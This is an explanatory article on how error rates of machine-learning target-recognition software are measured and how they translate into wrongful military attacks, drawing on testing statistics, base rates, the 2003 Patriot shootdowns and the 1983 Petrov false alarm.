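This probably happens because a model can fit a wrong label only by using irrelevant details of the picture. Relying on those details does little harm while conditions stay the same, but the model's answers can change when conditions do. In a simpler simulation with wrong labels, adding data raised accuracy under familiar conditions and lowered it under new ones. However, the satellite experiment scrambled labels half the time, which is extreme, and carefully checked military data should have far fewer labeling errors.

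A shortcut can also distort predictions of accuracy in a new place. An army may have only unlabeled pictures of the place, in which case it can have two networks label them and use how often the networks agree to estimate how often they are right. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that this method systematically overestimates accuracy when the training data contain a misleading cue. One probable reason is that networks with the same shortcut give the same wrong answers.

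Overall accuracy can also rise while accuracy on some kinds of picture falls. Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 80% to 90% on 95% of the pictures from a new city, but lowers it from 60% to 30% on the other 5%. Overall accuracy then rises from 79% to 87%, even though the error rate on the smaller group rises from 40% to 70%.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups in widely used tests. They found sets of related pictures on which the straight-line pattern broke down, even though it held for the test as a whole. Because they searched for exceptions, their results do not show how often a randomly chosen group would be one. The team separated out pictures that were simply difficult to classify, according to *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning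 metrics*, an MIT LIDS article about the research, so the groups were not just collections of hard pictures.

### Models that handle text and pictures

Many newer systems are multimodal models, which handle both text and pictures. They have learned far more about the world than a classifier trained only on labeled pictures, so they might avoid some mistakes that look absurd to people. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested five of them on 31,250 ImageNet pictures with new, carefully checked labels:

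| | Accuracy with original labels | Accuracy with new labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (multimodal) | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-VL (multimodal) | 68.7% | 76.7% |
| EVA-02 (conventional classifier) | 90.1% | 90.0% |

Faulty labels thus accounted for almost half of the gap between GPT-4o and the best conventional classifier. The new labels were not perfect either. When people rechecked difficult pictures on which GPT-4o's answer differed from the new labels, they accepted that answer, alone or as an additional label, in about half the cases.

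Multiple-choice questions also overstated the models' ability. Replacing random wrong options with ones that resembled the right answer lowered accuracy by 10–15%. A model that can tell a bus from a teapot, a cow and a violin may still mistake a bus for a launcher.

Kisel and colleagues marked answers right or wrong without judging how severe the errors were. GPT-4o had an error rate of 17.6%, compared with 10.0% for EVA-02, so it would make fewer gross errors only if the share of its errors that were gross was less than about 57% of EVA-02's share. For example, if 40% of EVA-02's errors were gross, GPT-4o's share would have to be below about 23%. GPT-4o's broad knowledge might keep its share that low, but the accuracy scores are not enough to tell whether it does.

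The scores are also a poor guide to today's best models. The version of GPT-4o in the test dates from August 2024, and the researchers left out GPT-5 because technical problems made it hard to test reliably. Newer models may well make far fewer gross errors. To find out whether they do in target recognition, people would have to review the models' mistakes one by one, as Vasudevan and colleagues did, using pictures from the sensors the software will rely on and the places where it will operate.

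## What testing can prove about very rare errors

People can review a classifier's mistakes only if some occur in the test. Suppose gross errors occur once in 100,000 inputs. A test on 20,000 pictures, the number Vasudevan and colleagues worked with, would have an 82% chance of containing none. A test without gross errors puts an upper limit on their rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero.

Let p be the share of inputs on which the classifier makes a gross error. The chance of getting through n independent trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean test is. Statisticians usually rule out rates that would give a clean test less than 5% of the time:

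e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

Under the rule of three, if n trials produce no errors, the error rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without an error.

A single failure raises the limit considerably. The chance of seeing at most one failure is about e^(−np) × (1 + np), which falls to 5% when np is 4.74. More failures raise the limit further:

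| Failures seen | Upper limit on the error rate | Limit after 300,000 trials | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 1 in 63,000 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 1 in 48,000 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.51/n | 1 in 29,000 | 1,051,000 |

Testers have to choose the number of trials in advance. If they plan 300,000 trials but extend the test to 474,000 after seeing one failure, they give the classifier a second chance to pass. A classifier with a true failure rate of exactly one in 100,000 would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

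Good classifiers can also fail such a test. One with a true error rate of one in 300,000, three times better than required, would get through 300,000 trials without an error only 37% of the time. It would have to be almost 60 times better than required to pass 95% of the time.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem long before modern classifiers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered flight software allowed to fail with a probability of only one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Such software would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

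Programmers normally fix each fault they find, so Butler and Finelli asked whether the falling failure rate could predict when the software would be good enough. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

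They also warned against assuming that backup versions fail independently. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the problem in terms of belief. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and sees it run for a time t₀ without failure should judge the chance of a further failure-free time t as follows:

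chance of no failure = t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 error-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. An even chance of another billion error-free hours would require a billion error-free hours of testing first.

Fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure rose from 289 units after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130. That is less than a fourfold improvement, and it took almost 12 times as much testing in total. Frequent faults show up early, so those that remain are rare and fixing each one helps little. Classifiers also improve more slowly as the errors that remain come from the long tail of rare cases.

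Self-driving cars made this problem more widely known. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles as a benchmark. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

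Showing an improvement takes far longer. If the cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of proving it would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. For a 5% improvement, it would need 215 billion miles. Less serious harms are much easier to measure because they are more common. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

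A classifier can be tested faster than a car or an aircraft because a computer can classify 300,000 stored pictures quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that even a one-in-a-billion failure requirement is testable if a system receives inputs rarely in use and testers can run them fast. For target recognition, the hard part is getting 300,000 independent pictures that resemble those the software will process, and labeling them correctly.

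### Why war is harder to test for than roads

The rule of three covers only conditions like those in the test. A car company can test its cars every day on the streets where customers will drive, but an army can't photograph its next war in advance and has to use pictures from test ranges, exercises and earlier wars. Suppose a classifier never errs in clear weather but makes a gross error on one picture in 1,000 in snow. It could pass 300,000 trials in clear weather, which would seem to limit its rate of gross errors to one in 100,000. If a tenth of its work is then in snow, its real rate is one in 10,000, ten times that limit.

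Small changes in conditions can make a system perform worse. The National Academies report describes a racing drone whose learned controller beat a human champion by half a second but lost easily to human champions after the track changed slightly. Developers can specify the conditions in which a system should work, but *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) calls checking such a specification an open research question.

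Military trials are also seldom independent. Testers might have 300,000 video frames, but only 300 from each of 1,000 vehicles. A common correction for such groups is:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of frames per vehicle and r is the correlation between errors on frames of the same vehicle. If r is 0.1, the 300,000 frames are equivalent to about 9,700 independent trials, and a test with no errors shows only that the error rate is below about one in 3,200. If r is 1, the frames are equivalent to 1,000 trials and the limit is one in 333.

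A clean test covers only the camouflage and decoys that existed when the pictures were taken, and the opponent then changes what the software sees. Road conditions change too, but for self-driving cars Kalra and Paddock could suggest pilot studies, with rules that regulators revise as they learn. The military counterpart of a pilot study is combat, where an error may kill people and the attacker may never find out what the target was.

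Software updates weaken the evidence further. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can make a program less reliable by any amount, so a failure-free record from before the repair cannot show that the repaired version is reliable. Yan and colleagues measured negative flips, which are errors a retrained classifier makes on inputs the old version got right. Developers can easily run the new version on the old test pictures. But if they used failures on those pictures to guide the retraining, the new version may do well on them without doing well on others, so they need fresh pictures. An army that retrains its software every few weeks to keep up with an opponent may never collect enough fresh pictures.

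### Methods that need fewer trials

Testers need fewer trials if they concentrate on cases they expect to be difficult. Suppose one vehicle in 1,000 is a bus with plated windows, and the classifier correctly identifies 3,000 different simulated ones. By the rule of three, its error rate on plated buses is below one in 1,000, so these buses add less than one error per million vehicles. Random testing would need about 3 million vehicles to include 3,000 such buses.

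This assumes that plated buses are no more common than expected and that the classifier responds to the simulated ones as it would to real ones. The infrared detector that confused an SUV with an armored carrier made fewer errors after its developers improved their computer-generated pictures, so realism can affect the error rate. The result also covers only the kind of case the testers thought of.

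Importance sampling extends this idea to an estimate of the overall error rate. Testers generate dangerous cases more often than they occur in use, then correct for having done so by giving each failure a weight:

weight = probability of the case in use / probability of the case in the test

Suppose a certain combination of bus, snow and viewing angle occurs once in 10,000 inputs, but the simulator generates it in half of 1,000 runs. Each failure on it gets a weight of (1/10,000)/(1/2), or 1/5,000. If the classifier fails on it in 100 runs, the estimated error rate is 100/1,000 × 1/5,000, or one in 50,000. With ordinary sampling, testers would need 50,000 runs on average to see one such failure.

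The method assumes that testers know both probabilities and that the simulator often generates every important kind of failure. If the classifier also fails on one in 10,000 ordinary inputs, the 500 ordinary runs have a 95% chance of missing this, which would make the estimate about six times too low. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to harmful answers by steering a language model toward them. Researchers can calculate the weights because a language model assigns a probability to everything it writes, but nobody has such probabilities for scenes in a future war.

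Bayesian arguments add evidence from outside the test, such as the record of similar software. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a classifier's error rate is one in a million, and assign the other 10% to a rate of one in 10,000. After 30,000 clean trials, the probability of the worse rate falls from 10% to 0.6%. This is strong support for the lower rate, and it takes a tenth of the 300,000 clean trials that the rule of three requires for an upper limit of one in 100,000.

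But the engineers assumed that no rate in between was possible. If the worse rate is one in 50,000, the same clean trials lower its probability only from 10% to about 6%. Littlewood and Strigini found that, in general, when the required error rate is far below what a test can measure, almost all the confidence has to come from prior belief. They doubted that a development method's record could justify such belief. If one starts with no opinion about a method, and it has succeeded on all n earlier products, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes.

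Expert opinion has the same weakness. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the error rate is below one in 100,000 but can't rule out any higher rate. The chance of an error on the next input could then be as high as about 1%, almost entirely because the expert may be wrong. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) study how to draw cautious conclusions from such statements. They expect safety arguments to continue to need expert judgment.

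### Extrapolating from near misses

A test without failures can still contain near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used them to predict failures in language models. For each request in a test, they measured the probability p that the model would give a harmful answer, even if it usually refused. They then converted p to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

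Extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest score rises by about the same amount each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

For target recognition, p could be the classifier's confidence that a bus is a launcher. Suppose that in a test on 1,000 buses, this confidence exceeds 1% for one bus in 100 and 10% for one in 1,000. The value of −ln p then halves, from 4.6 to 2.3, as buses become ten times rarer. If it keeps halving, the forecast is:

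| Share of buses | Their confidence in "launcher" is at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 32% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 56% | Forecast |

The confidence would pass 50% for about one bus in 54,000, although no bus in the test came close.

Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. An error of a factor of ten is large for a weapon, but the method can warn testers of a problem that an ordinary test would miss.

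Jones and colleagues' method assumes that requests in use come from the same population as those in the test, and they did not study opponents who adapt. The method also assumes that the worst cases follow the same trend as the near misses. If scores rise gradually for ordinary buses but jump straight to 99% for a plated bus, a test without plated buses won't reveal the jump, so the missing mass is a problem here too.

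Developers can instead search directly for inputs that make the software fail. Jones and colleagues note that such a search may find failures too rare to matter and may miss common ones by testing the wrong inputs.

### Choosing figures that look good

Even a well-designed test can mislead if developers choose which results to report. The truck classifier from the earlier example correctly rejected 99% of the images without trucks but found only 9% of the trucks. A sales brochure could truthfully report only the 99%, and buyers would not learn that the classifier misses most trucks.

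Repeated testing can also produce a misleading pass. Suppose a buyer requires an error rate below one in 10,000, and a developer tests 20 versions on 30,000 fresh pictures each. If every version's true error rate is exactly one in 10,000, each has a 5% chance of making no errors in its test, but the chance that at least one version makes none is 64%. The developer can then report only that version's result.

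Janssens and Middeldorp (2026), in *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, describe two invented cases of such practices in systems that defend against drones. In one, a start-up wins a contract with good accuracy figures but has trained and tested its software only on fixed-wing drones. The software misses a drone with rotors at a public event. In the other, an army requires 85% accuracy, and an employee of the manufacturer adjusts the data until the software reaches it. All the training data come from good weather. During a hailstorm, the system triggers too early and the base is destroyed.

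The invented cases show how a fixed threshold gives developers a reason to adjust the test, though they can't show how common this is. Janssens and Middeldorp propose that developers register their research design in advance, along with any later updates. A buyer could then see how many versions the developer tried and which data it left out. Janssens and Middeldorp consider manipulation very difficult or even impossible to discover afterwards. That seems too pessimistic for their first case, since a buyer with its own pictures of drones with rotors would have noticed the problem quickly.

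### Independent testing in the United States

The rule of three applies to independent testers too, but they can find large problems with few pictures by testing in conditions the developer neglected. If a classifier mislabels 5% of buses in snow, testers who try 60 pictures of different buses in snow have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

In the United States, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees such testing for major weapons, and the military services run most of the tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He also ended its contractor support, though the office could later ask for some back. Hegseth called the functions to be cut redundant or non-essential,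 and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the change in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Before the cut, the testing office had 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's article on the audit, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO found that the cuts left the testing office less able to oversee testing of the 173 weapon programs on its list in 2025. The office's staff told the auditors that they had to take on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both, and that this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

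Military Times reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) that the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024, before the cuts, specifically to expand its oversight of programs on a fast-track route for new weapons. But in February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programs on that route. GAO identified a risk, not a weapon that had failed because of the cuts, and its review covered all kinds of weapons rather than just target-recognition software. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the spread of AI and complex software would increase the need for expert testers (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*).

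In 2026 the office also removed its annual reports from public view, including ones that had been online for years, and it now requires a Defense Department access card to read them. An official said adversaries could use AI to compile the military's weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That is a real risk, since a list of conditions in which a classifier fails would help an enemy create them. But without the reports, the public has little way to compare a manufacturer's accuracy figures with what independent testers found.

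## How small error rates become wrongful attacks

The share of a classifier's alarms that are false depends on both its false-alarm rate and the base rate, which is the share of real targets among all the objects it examines. Suppose the software examines 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. It finds 95% of the launchers and mislabels 1% of the other 99,900 vehicles as launchers. That produces 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so an army that attacked every vehicle labeled "launcher" would be wrong about nine times in ten.

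### Rare targets among many vehicles

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the general formula, which comes from Bayes' theorem:

share of alarms that are true = s × b / (s × b + q × (1 − b))

Here s is the share of real targets that the system finds, q is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate. With 100 launchers among 100,000 vehicles, lower false-alarm rates have these effects:

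| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 1 | 99% |

Each tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate therefore matters a great deal, because it prevents nine-tenths of the remaining mislabelings. But a classifier that mislabels only one ordinary vehicle in 1,000 is still wrong about half the time when it reports a launcher. For about 99% of its launcher reports to be correct, as the attack threshold in the earlier example requires, its false-alarm rate must fall to one in 100,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes about 300,000 independent trials without a false alarm.

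Finding more of the launchers barely raises the share of alarms that are true. If the system found all 100 at a false-alarm rate of 1%, that share would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. If a stricter detection threshold cut false alarms tenfold, the share would be 49% if the system still found as many launchers as before, but 38% if it found only 60.

People often overlook the base rate and assume that a 1% false-alarm rate means that 99% of alarms are true. In 2000 the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson warned of this mistake in detecting intruders on computer networks, where attacks are rare among huge numbers of harmless events. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, finds that the problem persists, partly because people still don't appreciate how low the false-alarm rate has to be.

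The same classifier can be reliable in one place and unreliable in another because the base rate of targets differs. At a military base where half the vehicles are launchers, a system with a 1% false-alarm rate gives alarms that are correct 99% of the time. Searching a wider area usually lowers the base rate. If an army cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.01% but then searches a million vehicles that include the same 100 launchers, it gets about 100 false alarms again, and only half of its alarms are correct.

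*Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020) reports a search of satellite images covering about 90,000 square kilometers of southeastern China, an area with 16 known missile sites. An older network, 96.4% accurate in testing, had produced about 2,100 candidate sites. A newer one, 99.4% accurate, produced 354. Both found all 16 real sites. The newer network had a sixth of the older one's error rate and produced a sixth as many candidates, but more than 95% of its candidates were still false.

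The researchers then looked for the parts of a missile site, such as launch pads and launch vehicles, around each candidate. This cut the error rate by more than 85% without losing a real site. A cut of 85% would reduce the 338 false candidates to about 50.

A list of mostly false alarms can still be useful to people who have time to check it. In the earlier study, reviewers went through the 2,100 candidates in about 42 minutes, 81 times faster than a search by eye alone. Each false candidate took about a second to review. If a weapon could attack the candidates without that check, each false one could lead to a wrongful attack.

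### More decisions, more mistakes

Suppose each decision to attack has a chance p of being wrongful. The chance of at least one wrongful attack in n decisions is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This assumes that p is the same every time and that the errors are independent. The expected number of wrongful attacks is n × p even if the errors are not independent.

| Chance of error per decision | Decisions | Expected wrongful attacks | Chance of at least one |
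|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 5 | 99% |

If an army cuts its error rate to a tenth but makes ten times as many decisions, it carries out as many wrongful attacks as before. With 50 times as many decisions, it carries out five times as many wrongful attacks. At the pace of the American strikes on Iran, about 2,000 targets in four days, an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean two wrongful attacks in that time.

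Commanders choose how many attacks to carry out, so greater accuracy does not itself cause the extra attacks. But software that finds targets faster makes more attacks possible, and a low error rate can make the larger number seem acceptable.

If errors come in clusters, the expected number stays the same, but wrongful attacks happen on fewer occasions and several at a time.

### The same fault in every copy

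Mistakes are likely to cluster when many weapons run the same software. Suppose 100 patrols enter a city, and each encounters one bus of a local type with plated windows. If each patrol has its own observer, and each observer independently has a 1% chance of mistaking the bus for a launcher, the patrols will make one mistake on average, and five or more in only about one operation in 300.

Suppose all the patrols rely on copies of one classifier, and there is a 1% chance that it mislabels this type of bus. In 99 operations out of 100, no patrol makes a mistake, and in the remaining one, all 100 do. The average is still one mistake per operation, but an army could carry out dozens of operations without an error and take this as proof that the software was safe.

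Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one model for all decisions of a certain kind. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarizes the concern, which Kleinberg and Raghavan formalized in 2021: if many institutions use the same model, their errors become perfectly correlated, and having many decision-makers no longer provides any protection. On a battlefield, the errors would be less than perfectly correlated, because drones see the same bus from different angles and distances, and some copies of the model might identify it correctly.

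Even when models' errors are only partly correlated, combining the models can lose most of its benefit. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of a language model forecast the answers to 50 questions. The copies sometimes disagreed, but together they were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time.

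An army could make its weapons less likely to fail all at once by giving them different models. But different models share many errors, so much of the fleet could still misidentify the same unusual bus.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture in areas such as hiring and lending makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere. Missile strikes raise a different concern because they can't be undone, whereas a wrongly rejected applicant can apply again. A shared model has a clear advantage for an army because developers who find a fault can correct every copy at once. But someone has to notice the fault first, and the weapons may go on attacking in the meantime.

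### How much damage before someone stops it

This delay is central to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016). Scharre, a defense analyst, argues that a weapon's danger depends on how much damage it can do after it starts to fail and before a person can stop it. That damage depends on how destructive the weapon is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long a person takes to step in. Because identical weapons probably share the same flaw, commanders have to add up the possible damage from all those in operation.

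Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars, two real and two hypothetical. He supposes that they all share a flaw that makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | How it searches | Possible damage from the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | Flies for about 4.5 minutes toward a radar that a person has chosen | One wrong target per launch; the operator can stop launching |
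| Harpy, a loitering munition | Searches a wide area for more than 2.5 hours | One wrong target per launch; recalling those in the air may be impossible |
| Drone that asks for approval | Searches a wide area but waits for a person before each attack | One wrong target before the operator can stop further attacks |
| Autonomous drone | Searches for perhaps 8 to 24 hours and attacks by itself | As many wrong targets as it has missiles |

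Suppose an army has 50 autonomous drones with four missiles each, and a flaw makes them attack buses. If each drone finds a bus every half hour and commanders recall the fleet after an hour, the drones carry out about 100 wrongful attacks. If commanders cannot contact them, the drones can carry out 200. If a single operator has to approve every attack and recognizes the mistake after the first, the drones carry out one.

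Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one under human control, and that a person may not prevent the first wrongful attack. He argues that people make different mistakes, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same one at the same time. This argument is convincing for soldiers who look at the vehicles themselves, but weaker for operators with the same training who see the same wrong label on their screens, since they may all approve the attack.

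The argument also depends on someone finding out quickly that an attack was wrong. An operator who sees only a burning vehicle on a blurry video may believe it was a launcher and approve the next attack too. Small, cheap munitions can cause a similar problem even though each attacks only once, because an army can launch hundreds before it learns what the first ones hit.

### A British jet classified as a missile

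Two military incidents show how a misclassification can lead toward an attack, and what people can and can't do once a machine has given a wrong answer. Neither incident involved machine learning, so they are not evidence of how often a learned classifier fails.

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot air-defense battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the jet had just begun its descent, and its friend-or-foe system did not reply to the battery's signal, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery also lacked the codes for an unencrypted backup signal that all coalition aircraft used.

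The Patriot's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered models worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The jet's descent met the criteria, and the crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery.

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognizing false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had limited information about the surrounding airspace. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the jet's flight path changed.

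The error was catastrophic but perhaps not gross, because the crew saw a symbol on a screen rather than the aircraft itself, and a competent person with the same view might well have made the same error.

The low base rate of enemy missiles also made any alarm the crew saw more likely to be false. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software had mistaken just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. The 60 Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. The board concluded that the largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace with many friendly aircraft.

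Scharre writes that the army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic attacks, but this did not prevent another kind of failure. On 2 April, a battery falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the system to "ready", apparently without realizing that it would then fire by itself. The Patriot missile hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Center for Naval Analyses account in which the operator instead approved the computer's recommendation to fire without independently checking the information. In both accounts, the operator could have prevented the launch but did not understand the situation well enough to do so.

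Brookings adds that Patriot crews may now engage aircraft only in manual mode, while they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. That rule protects an aircraft only if the computer classifies it as one. It would not have protected the Tornado, which the computer had labeled an anti-radiation missile.

### Five missiles that did not exist

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, checking warnings from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported five US nuclear missile launches, one after another.

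Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstruct the probable cause. The satellites watched American missile fields at a shallow angle so that missiles would stand out against black space and the atmosphere would absorb most of the reflected sunlight. The designers chose this angle to avoid false alarms, but it caused one that night, close to the equinox, when the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana were in a rare alignment. High clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight towards the satellite, and the software mistook it for the hot exhaust of missiles.

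Petrov told the BBC (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that the system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest", and that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks. If those checks all used data from the same satellite, one misleading reflection could have passed them all. Petrov also had some independent evidence from radar operators, who told him they had detected no missiles, but his instructions were to rely on the computer.

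He reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He reasoned that the United States would start a nuclear war with a massive strike, not with five missiles, and he found the strength of the alert suspicious. He thought the odds that the alert was false were only about even. After 23 minutes without an explosion, he knew he had been right.

It is uncertain whether the report of an attack would have led to war. Forden and colleagues think the alert may have gone to the General Staff automatically, and senior commanders might have rejected it too. The Soviet Union later appears to have added a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that sunlight could not cause false alarms on both satellites at once. That cross-check did not exist in 1983, and Petrov believed that any of his colleagues, who unlike him had only a military education, would have reported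 an attack.

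## How well human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Petrov rejected an alarm that had passed all of the computer's checks. How many wrongful attacks a reviewer prevents depends on how often the machine errs and how often the reviewer notices:

wrongful attacks = proposed targets × machine's error rate × chance that the reviewer passes an error

If software proposes 1,000 targets and 1% are wrong, reviewers have ten errors to find. If they catch 80% of the errors, two wrongful attacks go ahead, and if they catch 30%, seven do.

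Better software may not reduce wrongful attacks if it makes reviewers less careful. Suppose a new version halves the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, but reviewers, who now seldom see a mistake, catch only 50% of errors instead of 80%. Wrongful attacks would then rise from an average of 2 per 1,000 targets to 2.5.

A reviewer could catch every error by rejecting every target, so reviewers should also be judged on how many real targets they wrongly reject. A reviewer who rejects 5% of the 990 real targets loses about 50 of them, which gives commanders a reason to push for quick approval.

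The formula uses the reviewer's performance on the targets the machine got wrong, which can be much worse than the reviewer's overall accuracy. Suppose a reviewer misjudges 50 of the 1,000 targets. If those mistakes are unrelated to the machine's, the reviewer will pass one of the ten errors about half the time. If both misjudge the same blurred pictures, the reviewer might pass six. A reviewer who misjudges 100 targets, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the machine's, would pass only one on average. People who err differently from the machine are therefore useful even if they are less accurate, whereas a second classifier often makes the same mistakes as the first.

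Gross errors should be the easiest to catch, but only if the reviewer takes the time to look and can see the object itself. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could not see the aircraft.

### Experiments with aircraft pictures

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could switch to it.

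The chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a middling background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who had got every practice picture right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who had got none right. These figures combine good and bad advice, so they measure how much people relied on the AI but not how many of its errors they accepted.

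In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where the visible features were enough to find the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%.

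Those percentages seem to include the trials in which the AI was right, about half of the total. In the researchers' statistical model, cadets had an 8% chance of following the AI's advice when it was wrong, and civilians had an 18% chance.

Even these figures leave out people who had already made the same mistake before they saw the advice. The cadets were right 77% of the time in practice. If they did equally well on the easier test pictures, then out of 100 wrong AI answers, 23 would match the cadet's own wrong answer, and in about eight more cases a cadet who had been right would switch to the AI's answer. The cadets would catch the other 69 or so. The civilians were right only 52% of the time in practice, hardly better than guessing, and would catch about 34. The practice rounds had no time limit, so the true figures are probably lower.

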